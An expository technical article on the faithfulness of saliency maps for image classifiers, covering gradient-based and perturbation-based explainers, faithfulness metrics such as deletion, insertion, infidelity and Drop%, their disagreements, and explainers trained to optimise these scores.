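# The faithfulness of saliency maps for image classifiers, and training on augmented data to improve it

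## Saliency maps and what it means for one to be faithful

A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to an image classifier's output. People usually view it as a heatmap over the image. The procedure that produces the map, called the explainer, works on a trained classifier without changing its design, so the map is a post-hoc explanation. Engineers use these maps to find out why a classifier made a mistake, or whether it relies on something in the image that it should ignore. Both uses require the map to be faithful, meaning that the parts it marks as important are the parts the classifier used.

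Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *EDDA*, took training images of a whale, a mushroom and a motorcycle and blacked out the half of each image that Grad-CAM, a widely used explainer, had scored as least important. Their classifier then labelled the whale a pine tree and both the mushroom and the motorcycle lamps. Either the remaining half of each image lacked what the classifier needed, or the black areas themselves caused the errors. Li and colleagues then trained a classifier on images masked according to its own saliency maps, and that classifier's labels did not change when the images were masked. This result alone doesn't show whether the maps had become more accurate or the classifier had only learned to cope with blacked-out images.

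### Scores, confidence and gradients

An image classifier is a function. Its input $x$ is an image, stored as a long list of numbers (three per pixel for a colour image), and its output is a list of class scores $S_c(x)$, one for each class $c$. The technical name for these scores is logits. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

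$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

The value of $P_c$ for the predicted class is the classifier's confidence.

A classifier's confidence in a class can change while the score for that class stays the same. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives "fish" a score of 5 and "bird" a score of 3, which makes its confidence in "fish" 0.88. If someone covers a patch of the picture and only the bird score drops, from 3 to 1, the confidence in "fish" rises to 0.98. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw scores when they generated images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise the softmax value merely by lowering the other classes' scores.

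The classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the image in successive layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where in the image some pattern occurs. Training adjusts the network's internal weights, over many passes through a set of labelled images, until its predictions match the labels. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images to that set, such as noisy copies or copies with a square blanked out, so that the network learns to classify correctly despite the changes. Simonyan and colleagues already zeroed out random parts of the training images for the network whose saliency maps they published in 2013.

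The gradient of a class score with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that value increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network, so gradient-based maps take little compute.

### How the explainers compute a map

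The oldest of the explainers that matter here is the input gradient. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w_c^T x + b_c$, where the size of each weight in $w_c$ measures how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For a pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ they took the largest absolute value over the colour channels $k$:

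$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

A pixel scores high if a tiny change in its colour would change the class score a lot.

The input gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gradient gives no importance to the only input.

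Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel value itself:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The product of the gradient and the input estimates, to first order, how much the class score would fall if a pixel's value were set to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives this interpretation. The product's sign also shows whether the input raises or lowers the output, which the gradient's sign alone does not. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) illustrates this with the linear model $f(x) = \omega x$. When $x$ is negative and $\omega$ is positive, the input lowers the output, but only the product is negative. However, a pixel whose value is zero always scores zero, so if zero encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Multiplying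 by the input also doesn't help with the flat function above, where the input is two but the gradient is zero, so the product is still zero.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat regions by collecting gradients along a path. One chooses a baseline image $x'$, often all black, and moves in a straight line from it to the real image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

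Here $F$ is the output being explained. The method fades the image in from black, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the change in its value. For the function that flattens at 1, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the result is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Another axiom requires that a feature score zero if the function does not depend on it. Such axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance, so the choice still rests on assumptions. The baseline is one of these assumptions, and with a black baseline, black pixels still score zero.

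SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

A pixel scores high if the class score is sensitive to it across images close to the original, not just at the original itself. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed in *SmoothGrad* that the partial derivatives of an image network change sharply between images that look identical to humans. They argued that a local average of the derivatives would be more meaningful than their value at any single image.

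Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. Writing $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ for the number of cells in it, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average sensitivity of the class score to feature map $k$, and a region scores high when feature maps with large positive weights are active there. The ReLU sets regions that count against the class to zero. The result is a coarse grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. For VGG-16, a standard network, the grid has 14 by 14 cells.

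Two other explainers, LIME and SHAP, are often used for comparison, and neither needs gradients. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), switches parts of the input on and off, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to those outputs near the original input. SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, switches features one at a time from a baseline to their actual values and scores each feature by its average effect on the output over all possible orders, which economists call the Shapley value.

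### Faithful maps and plausible maps

These explainers generally produce different maps for the same classifier and photograph. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that the temptation to prefer the one that looks right had confused the evaluation of explanations in language processing. They distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

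A classifier that has seen fish almost only in photographs of the sea may learn to recognise "fish" by the water, a shortcut that Li and colleagues mention as a risk in biased datasets. For such a classifier, a map that highlights the water and leaves the fish dark is faithful, although it looks like a malfunction. A map that neatly outlines the fish is plausible but unfaithful. Someone who saw only that map would expect the classifier to recognise a fish on a market stall, where it is likely to fail.

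Selvaraju and colleagues report a real case of the same kind. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images per class from a search engine. It did well on further images from the search engine but less well on their test images, with 82% accuracy. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network was labelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. After the researchers balanced the training images by gender, keeping the number of images constant, a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. An evaluator who rewarded maps for highlighting stethoscopes would have given the useful maps a low score. The account is credible because the pattern of errors and the effect of the new data provided separate evidence for the maps.

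Many early evaluations rewarded maps for highlighting the right object. Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into bounding boxes and entered them in an object-localisation contest, where the boxes missed in 46.4% of cases. This tests how well a classifier can be used to find objects, which is a legitimate aim, but it would penalise the faithful map in the fish example. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human judgement and human-made reference labels as tests of faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model by looking at it, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation.

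They also rule out a subtler test, whether users do better at a task when they see the explanations. Their counterexample is a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation is highlighted, so their decisions improve even though the particular words and marks are chosen at random.

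Conversely, a map that looks noisy may be faithful. Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad mostly by visual coherence, meaning whether the highlights fell on the object, but they acknowledged that the speckle in raw gradient maps might describe the network accurately, since scattered pixels could be central to its decision. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished an oddly behaving model from an oddly behaving explainer. Axioms constrain the explainer but provide no way to check a particular map against a particular classifier.

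Testing whether a saliency map is faithful requires changing the image and observing how the model's output changes. In an early attempt, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the results with the saliency maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient-based method. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful, which is true by this measure, though 0.254 is a weak correlation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to deviate from the model on some inputs, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They ask researchers to assess the degree of faithfulness for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than label an explanation faithful or unfaithful.

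### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

A graded notion needs a number. Two of the most widely borrowed come from work on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations in language processing, start from a rationale $r$, the piece of the input that an explanation marks as important. Let $x \setminus r$ be the input without that piece and $c$ the class predicted for the full input. Then

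$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P_c(x) - P_c(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P_c(x) - P_c(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when one removes the marked piece, or rationale, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the confidence lost when one keeps only the rationale, so a low score means that the rationale is sufficient. Li and colleagues, who applied the idea to images, reverse the subtraction so that a higher score is better.

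A saliency map assigns continuous scores, so one must first choose a threshold for what counts as important. DeYoung and colleagues average over several thresholds, taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. For images, the deletion and insertion scores extend this idea to the full ranking of pixels. Deleting pixels also requires choosing what to replace them with, a difficulty that text mostly avoids because one can delete a word and close the gap.

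DeYoung and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare the plausibility and faithfulness of LIME and attention weights, the weights by which a network combines information from different words. They tested both on film reviews, with a classifier that scored 0.97 on the F1 measure of accuracy. The attention weights were more plausible, agreeing better with the words that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, where 1 is perfect). But they were less faithful as measured by comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187), and the two were nearly level on sufficiency.

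Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses the map's actual numbers, where sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only which parts come out on top. Let $\Phi(f, x)$ be the map for model $f$ and image $x$, and let $I$ be a random perturbation, a list of amounts to subtract from the pixel values. Infidelity is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_I \Big[ \big( I^T \Phi(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x - I)) \big)^2 \Big]$$

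The term $I^T \Phi(f,x)$ is the drop in output predicted from the map, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. For a linear model, using the weights as the map gives an infidelity of zero.

The best map depends on the choice of $I$. Yeh and colleagues worked out which map is best for various choices, and found that several familiar explainers are optimal for different ones. If the perturbations are vanishingly small changes to one pixel value at a time, the best map is the input gradient. If the perturbation is a single jump from the image to a baseline, any map that satisfies completeness (once multiplied by the size of the jump) is optimal, including Integrated Gradients. Perturbing random subsets of features, drawn with particular weights, leads to Shapley values. Infidelity can therefore be used to identify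 the most faithful explainer only after someone has decided which changes to the image count. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues favoured removing square patches, because removing scattered single pixels takes away little information when their neighbours stay in place.

### Two redundant patches

The definitions can contradict each other about the same map, and a small example is enough to show it. Imagine a photograph with a fish in each of two corners, patch A and patch B, and a classifier for which either fish will do. Let $a$ be 1 if patch A is visible and 0 if it is not, let $b$ do the same for patch B, and let the confidence be

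$$f(a, b) = a + b - ab$$

This equals 1 if at least one patch is visible and 0 if both are missing. Both are visible in the photograph. The table compares three maps whose scores sum to one. For infidelity, the perturbation is equally likely to remove A, B or both.

| Map highlights | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
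| Patch A only | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A and B equally | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Background only | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Patch A alone is perfectly sufficient, because the confidence stays at 1 when everything else is deleted. But it is only as comprehensive as the background, because the classifier can still use patch B when A is deleted. The same is true of B alone, with the patches swapped. A map of patch A therefore has the best possible score for sufficiency, but does no better than a map of the background on comprehensiveness or on this infidelity measure. If the perturbation always removes both patches together, the infidelity of the patch A map falls to zero.

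The definitions give different results in this example because they correspond to different questions, not because of a mistake in the arithmetic or a defect in the classifier. Patch A is enough for someone who wants to know whether the picture contains sufficient evidence for the label, but someone who wants to remove a misleading cue from the data needs both patches, since removing only A would leave the cue in place. DeYoung and colleagues found the same problem in text. The passages that annotators had marked were enough to support a label but often left out other passages that also supported it, so DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive annotations for several datasets.

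The map of both patches does best in every column, but it doesn't show whether the classifier needs either fish or both. Suppose a second classifier, $f(a,b) = ab$, needs both. With an empty baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each patch a score of 1/2 for both classifiers, so a viewer could not tell them apart from these maps. The input gradient differs between the two, but for the either-or classifier it is zero on both patches, because a small change to one fish makes no difference while the other is there. A heat-map has no notation for "or". Jacovi and Goldberg trace the difficulty to an assumption behind all such maps, that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. They report the assumption without endorsing it, and both fish classifiers violate it.

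In research on language models, too, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem that researchers approach through proxies, with conclusions that can vary between tasks and models.

### A relation between a map and a model

The definitions do share a form. Each measures how well a map fits a classifier, as the notation $\Phi(f, x)$ shows, so one can improve the fit by changing either the map or the classifier.

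One can try to make saliency maps more faithful by changing either the explainer or the classifier. SmoothGrad changes the explainer, and Yeh and colleagues found that a generalised form of its averaging lowered infidelity in most of their tests. Smilkov and colleagues also tried changing the classifier, and saw sharper maps from a network trained on noisy images, even without averaging at the explanation stage. Brocki and Chung trained one network on ordinary pictures of food and another on pictures with randomly blanked pixels and squares. They scored the fidelity of each network's maps by removing pixels in the order given by the map. For Integrated Gradients, the score was 11.6 with the ordinary network and 67.7 with the one trained on blanked pictures.

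Retraining, however, changes the classifier that the map is meant to explain. Suppose the fish classifier is retrained on images of fish in markets and of empty stretches of sea, and the map moves from the water to the fish. The old map was faithful to the old classifier, and the new map may be faithful to the new one. The new map therefore doesn't correct the old one, and it doesn't explain why the old classifier made its decisions. Faithfulness scores from before and after retraining are for different pairs of map and classifier. If the score rises, the cause may be a change in the map, in what the classifier relies on, or in how it reacts when pixels are removed to compute the score.

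## Measuring faithfulness by removing pixels

Most faithfulness scores for saliency maps come from one experiment. A researcher ranks the pixels of an image from most to least salient, removes them in that order, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. If the map ranks the pixels that the classifier uses above the others, confidence should fall sharply in the first steps. Researchers usually overwrite the removed pixels with black, an average colour or a blurred copy of the image. The main objection to the experiment is that a half-blackened photograph is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

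The earliest version is pixel flipping. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) inverted the pixels of handwritten digits in order of their scores and tracked the classifier's output. *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2016) applied region perturbation to photographs, overwriting small regions instead of single pixels.

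### Deletion and insertion

Take a photograph made of four patches, which a map ranks A, B, C, D from most to least salient. The classifier's confidence in its predicted class is 0.90 for the intact photograph. It is 0.50 with A covered, 0.20 with A and B covered, 0.10 with only D visible, and 0.05 with nothing visible. The deletion score is the area under this curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 (nothing removed) to 1 (everything removed). Each patch takes up a quarter of the axis and contributes the average of the confidence before and after its removal:

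$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.075) = 0.319$$

A lower area means a more faithful map. Covering the patches in the opposite order, D first and A last, gives confidences of 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.05, and an area of 0.664. The confidence hardly falls when the patches that the map ranks low are covered, as one would expect if the map ranks them correctly.

For a real image with $N$ pixels, let $x_{-k}$ be the image after the $k$ most salient pixels have gone. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the deletion score as a plain average:

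$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c(x_{-k})$$

With the 50,176 pixels of a typical input, the plain average is practically equal to the area under the curve. With four patches the two differ (the plain average is 0.21), so scores that use a few coarse steps depend on the summing rule. Region perturbation uses the same curve but reports the average fall from the starting confidence, so higher is better. In the example, the falls are 0, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, which average 0.55.

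Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the names "deletion" and "insertion" in *RISE*. They wanted a test that did not depend on where people had drawn the object's outline. Their explainer, also called RISE, covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the classifier's confidence when that mask is applied. The insertion score is again the area under the confidence curve, but here pixels are restored to a blank image, most salient first. With a good map, confidence should return quickly, so a higher score is better.

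*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that end the curve early, after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. In the example, stopping after one patch would give the same map and classifier a deletion score of 0.70 instead of 0.319.

### Why insertion is deletion in the opposite order

Restoring A to a blank image and removing D, C and B from the photograph both produce an image that shows only A. The insertion curve for the order A, B, C, D therefore passes through 0.05, 0.50, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90, which are the values for removing the least salient patch first, in reverse order. Reversing a curve doesn't change the area under it, so the insertion score is 0.664. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity as a step in a proof.

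Write $\pi$ for the map's ranking, $\bar\pi$ for the same ranking reversed, and $A(\cdot)$ for the area under the removal curve in a given order. Then

$$\mathrm{Ins} - \mathrm{Del} = A(\bar\pi) - A(\pi)$$

The ordering gap is the area between the two removal curves. In the example it is 0.664 − 0.319 = 0.345. Reversing the map's pixel ranking changes the gap's sign. If the ranking is random, every order is as likely as its reverse, so $A(\pi)$ and $A(\bar\pi)$ have the same average and the expected gap is zero for any classifier.

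Neither score has a fixed value for an uninformative ranking. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores for random pixel rankings on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, which ranged from 0.115 to 0.233 across four networks. A random ranking contains no information about any network, so this twofold difference comes entirely from how the networks respond to partly blank images. Gradient times input and occlusion, which slides a patch over the image and records the effect, each scored below the random ranking on three of the four networks.

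The identity holds only if deletion and insertion use the same fill, which some protocols don't do. The protocol of Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), an explainer for vision transformers, fills with black for deletion and with blur for insertion. A blurred background usually gives a classifier more information than a black one, so even a random ranking would tend to have a positive gap. Schinagl and colleagues scored the same explainers under this protocol and under their own, which averages over black, grey and blurred fills and uses each for both curves. Grad-CAM's gap was 0.212 under their protocol and 0.496 under MDA's. The difference can't be due to the fill alone, because the MDA protocol also restricts the test to 5,000 images on which the classifier is confident. Still, if two papers use different protocols, a gap of 0.4 in one may be a worse result than a gap of 0.3 in the other.

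### Drop%, Increase% and correlation

Drop% and Increase% replace the curve with a single comparison between the full image and a masked one. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues proposed them in *Grad-CAM++* (2018). For image $m$ out of $M$, let $Y_m$ be the confidence on the full image and $O_m$ the confidence on the image that keeps only what the map marks as salient:

$$\mathrm{Drop\%} = \frac{100}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\max(0,\; Y_m - O_m)}{Y_m}, \qquad \mathrm{Increase\%} = \frac{100}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[O_m > Y_m]$$

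If only patch A stays visible in the four-patch photograph, the confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.50, a relative drop of 44%. This form of Increase% counts the images whose confidence rises. Another version averages the size of the rise, as Drop% averages the size of the fall, so results from the two versions of Increase% cannot be compared.

There are also two ways to mask the image. One can keep a fixed share of the pixels and blank the rest, or, as Schinagl and colleagues do, scale the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiply the image by it. With multiplication, the result depends on the size of the saliency scores and not just on their order. A map that scores nearly every pixel close to 1 leaves the image almost untouched and gets a Drop% close to zero, even though it barely distinguishes important pixels from unimportant ones. Keeping a fixed share of the pixels prevents this.

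Faithfulness correlation uses the size of the scores in another way. One removes many different sets of pixels $I$, and correlates the total saliency of each set with the fall in confidence it causes:

$$\mathrm{corr}_I \Big( \sum_{i \in I} s_i,\;\; P_c(x) - P_c(x \setminus I) \Big)$$

Sensitivity-n is the same idea restricted to sets of one size, $n$. Both resemble infidelity, except that a correlation ignores the overall scale of the map. The result can depend heavily on which sets are removed. Guo and colleagues report a faithfulness correlation of 0.026 for their explainer on ImageNet, with the vision transformer DeiT as the classifier. For the same explainer, the same kind of correlation was 0.884 along one fixed sequence of removals. If the sets in such a sequence grow, their total saliency and the loss of confidence both tend to grow too, so even a mediocre map gets a high correlation.

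### Comparing two classifiers

A classifier's response to covered patches can change these scores even when the map stays the same. Suppose two more classifiers, one fragile and one tolerant, rank the four patches as the ordinary one does. On any partly covered photograph, the fragile classifier's confidence is halfway between the ordinary classifier's value and 0.05, while the tolerant classifier's is halfway between the ordinary value and 0.90. All three give 0.90 for the intact photograph and 0.05 for the fully covered one. The figures in the table are rounded.

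| Classifier | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Ordering gap | Drop when only A is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 0.238 | 0.410 | 0.173 | 69% |
| Ordinary | 0.319 | 0.664 | 0.345 | 44% |
| Tolerant | 0.556 | 0.729 | 0.173 | 22% |

The map is identical in every row and ranks the patches equally accurately, yet tolerance raises both the insertion score and the deletion score. Someone who replaced the ordinary classifier with the tolerant one would therefore report that the explanations had become more faithful if they used insertion and Drop%, but less faithful if they used deletion.

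The ordering gap is more robust because it cancels any change that raises both curves by the same amount, but it doesn't cancel a change that widens or narrows the distance between them. Moving from the fragile classifier to the ordinary one doubles the gap, although the map has not improved. So if training on masked images mainly makes a classifier less sensitive to black patches, the gap can rise for that reason alone. A falling gap is equally ambiguous, as the tolerant classifier shows.

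Removal curves can therefore serve as measurements of a classifier. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) use them to compare two copies of a vision transformer that started from the same weights. They trained one copy to classify birds and the other to help write captions for the same pictures, then trained both to classify the birds. They then masked patches in the order given by each of two explainers. The copy trained on captions lost confidence faster when the salient patches were masked first. The other copy was slightly more robust when the least salient patches were masked first.

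The caption-trained network's maps are more faithful than the other network's by the deletion score, but less faithful by the insertion score. Kibria and Lafond interpret the curves mainly as evidence of what the networks had learned, and they support this with annotations of the birds' parts, which the caption-trained network's maps matched more closely. However, a network that is simply more fragile under masking would also have lower deletion and insertion curves, like the fragile classifier in the table. The annotations cannot rule this out, because they show where the beak and wings are, not how covering a patch changes the network's output.

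### How far the metrics agree

Insertion and deletion can favour different maps even when the classifier is simple and masking does it no harm. Return to the photograph with two redundant fish, and suppose that the classifier needs at least one of them and loses half its confidence without the water:

$$f(a, b, w) = \max(a, b) \cdot \frac{1 + w}{2}$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $w$ are 1 if the first fish, the second fish and the water are visible, and 0 otherwise. The best ranking for insertion is one fish, then the water, then the other fish. The confidence goes 0, 0.5, 1, 1, for an area of 0.67, while a ranking with the water first or last gets 0.5. But the same ranking has the worst deletion score, also 0.67 against 0.5, because the second fish keeps supporting the prediction until the last step. A map scores well on insertion if its ranking quickly completes one set of evidence that is enough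 for the prediction, and well on deletion if its ranking quickly breaks up every such set. The ordering gap is zero for all six rankings, so it can't distinguish them.

Published comparisons show the same tension. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives both scores for LIME, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, RISE, the region-based method XRAI, and LRP and DeepLIFT, which pass the output back through the network layer by layer. On CIFAR, a set of tiny photographs, RISE ranked first and LIME last on both scores. On ImageNet, RISE was best at insertion, with 0.50, while LRP and DeepLIFT were best at deletion, with 0.014, but scored only 0.28 at insertion. The rank correlation between the two scores on ImageNet is about −0.75 across the seven explainers, so those that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. However, the deletion scores all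 lay between 0.014 and 0.086 and varied a lot from image to image, so the deletion ranking depends on small differences.

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) suggest in *Making Sense of Dependence* that a spread-out map does well at insertion because it adds relevant secondary information early, while a sharp map does well at deletion. When they varied how finely their own explainer divided 1,000 ImageNet photographs, insertion improved with a coarser grid and deletion with a sharper map. They prefer deletion because it starts from the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image, which is unlike a natural one. *Look at the Variance!* also recommends deletion and adds that the first few steps dominate both scores. By the identity above, both curves run between the same two endpoints, so the argument for deletion holds only to the extent that those early steps dominate. Deletion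 also cannot show whether the highlighted region is enough on its own.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) used reliability tests from psychometrics, the field that checks whether exam questions measure consistently. They found that researchers computed metrics of the same name in different ways, which changed the scores considerably, and that the metrics could be too inconsistent on individual maps to rank saliency methods.

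In a later and larger comparison, Guo and colleagues scored 15 explainers, including their own, on ten faithfulness metrics and ranked them on each. On ImageNet, the best explainer's average rank was between 3.3 and 4.4, depending on the classifier. It would have been 1 if the metrics had agreed. The choice of classifier affected the rankings as much as the choice of metric. Gradient times input came third for DeiT, with an average rank of 5.3, and last for the convolutional network EfficientNet, with 12.9.

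### Explainers built to score well

If deletion and insertion define a good map, one can optimise them directly. Schinagl and colleagues did this by training a neural network, AHA, to produce saliency maps for a fixed classifier. Both scores depend on sorting regions by saliency, and a tiny change in saliency usually leaves the order unchanged, so there is no gradient to learn from. They therefore replaced the sort with a soft version in which each region occupies a blend of neighbouring ranks. They then trained AHA to minimise the deletion score minus the insertion score, which amounts to maximising the ordering gap. An optional refinement adjusts AHA to each new image with a few more gradient steps.

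The table gives their results for a vision transformer on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. TIS removes subsets of the patches that the transformer takes as input, and MDA searches for the best order of patches separately for each image.

| Explainer | Deletion | Insertion | Ordering gap | Drop% | Increase% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.212 | 84.3 | 4.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 22.9 | 33.4 |
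| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 48.7 | 13.3 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 11.2 | 45.6 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 15.9 | 36.8 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 12.5 | 42.3 |

AHA and MDA have the same insertion score to four decimal places, but MDA's Drop%, where lower is better, is three times as high. MDA has a better deletion score than Integrated Gradients but twice its Drop%. An explainer that optimises the order of the patches does not necessarily give them scores whose magnitudes make a good mask.

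Guo and colleagues designed their explainer, DeepFaith, to do well on all ten metrics at once. They ran 14 existing explainers on 20,000 ImageNet images, discarded near-duplicate maps and any that fell below a threshold on any metric, and trained a network to imitate the rest. A second training objective rewards correlation between saliency and the effect of removal. With DeiT as the classifier, DeepFaith scored 0.568 on insertion and 0.127 on deletion, where lower is better. A version trained on the correlation objective alone scored almost as well on insertion (0.552) but much worse on deletion (0.380).

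The same ten metrics selected the training maps and judged the result, so DeepFaith's first place partly reflects how well it learned its target. Guo and colleagues argue that the target is sound because a map that is optimal for the correlation metrics is also optimal for deletion, insertion and the other metrics. Their proof assumes that such a map exists, but no map that gives each patch one number can be optimal for the classifier with two fish and water. Removing the water lowers the prediction more than removing one fish, so the water must have a higher score than either fish. The water and one fish must then have a higher total score than the two fish. But removing both fish eliminates the prediction, while removing the water and one fish only halves it, so the two fish should have the higher total.

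Search goes further than training. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, build on a greedy method that divides the image into about 64 regions, tries each remaining region in turn and keeps the one that helps the score most. It runs the classifier about 4,100 times per image. Their addition, TRACE, first looks for a good starting set of eight regions by sampling many sets and drawing more often on regions that appear in the best ones. On photographs that a ResNet-101 classified correctly, the results were:

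| Explainer | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 |

The classifier was the same throughout, so a change in its tolerance to masks cannot explain why insertion rose from 0.466 to 0.848. In a narrow sense these maps are more faithful, since they predict the effect of masking much better. But TRACE improved insertion while worsening deletion, and other results cast doubt on how much a high score tells us about the evidence the classifier used. In a test on 100 images with another network, greedy search alone scored 0.839 on insertion. When Gu and colleagues started it from randomly chosen regions, it still scored about 0.826. The search can make up for much of a poor start, but the small drop suggests that many different rankings score nearly the same.

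They also tried starting sets of four, six and eight regions, which gave insertion scores of 0.868, 0.870 and 0.872. Yet the top four regions of the eight-region set had only 43% in common with the four-region set. Quite different regions can therefore restore the prediction about equally well. As with the two redundant fish, each map may be correct but incomplete.

A trained explainer's maps can also fail to reflect changes to the classifier, as Schinagl and colleagues showed with a planted shortcut. They fine-tuned the vision transformer on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, until it recognised all sunglasses images with the circle. AHA, which they had trained on the original classifier, still highlighted the usual features of the class, because without refinement it doesn't use the classifier to produce its maps. Over five refinement steps on the new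 classifier, the highlights moved towards the circle. DeepFaith doesn't use the classifier after training either, so good scores for such an explainer on the classifier it learned from do not carry over to a retrained one.

Optimisation can also raise a score by finding masks that exploit a quirk of the classifier. Schinagl and colleagues expected this to happen if they optimised single pixels, because the explainer could learn fine patterns that target weaknesses of a particular architecture. So during training they ranked blocks 8 to 32 pixels wide, shifted the grid at random and penalised isolated peaks. They also tested AHA on metrics outside its training objective. On ROAD, which fills in removed pixels less conspicuously, AHA's difference between the two removal orders was 0.555, ahead of TIS with 0.543 and MDA with 0.498. On MAS, which takes the size of the saliency scores into account,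 MDA came first with 0.497, followed by AHA with 0.471 and TIS with 0.230. AHA's good results therefore do not come only from fitting its two training scores. But ROAD and MAS also alter the image, so a quirk in how the classifier reacts to altered images could affect them too.

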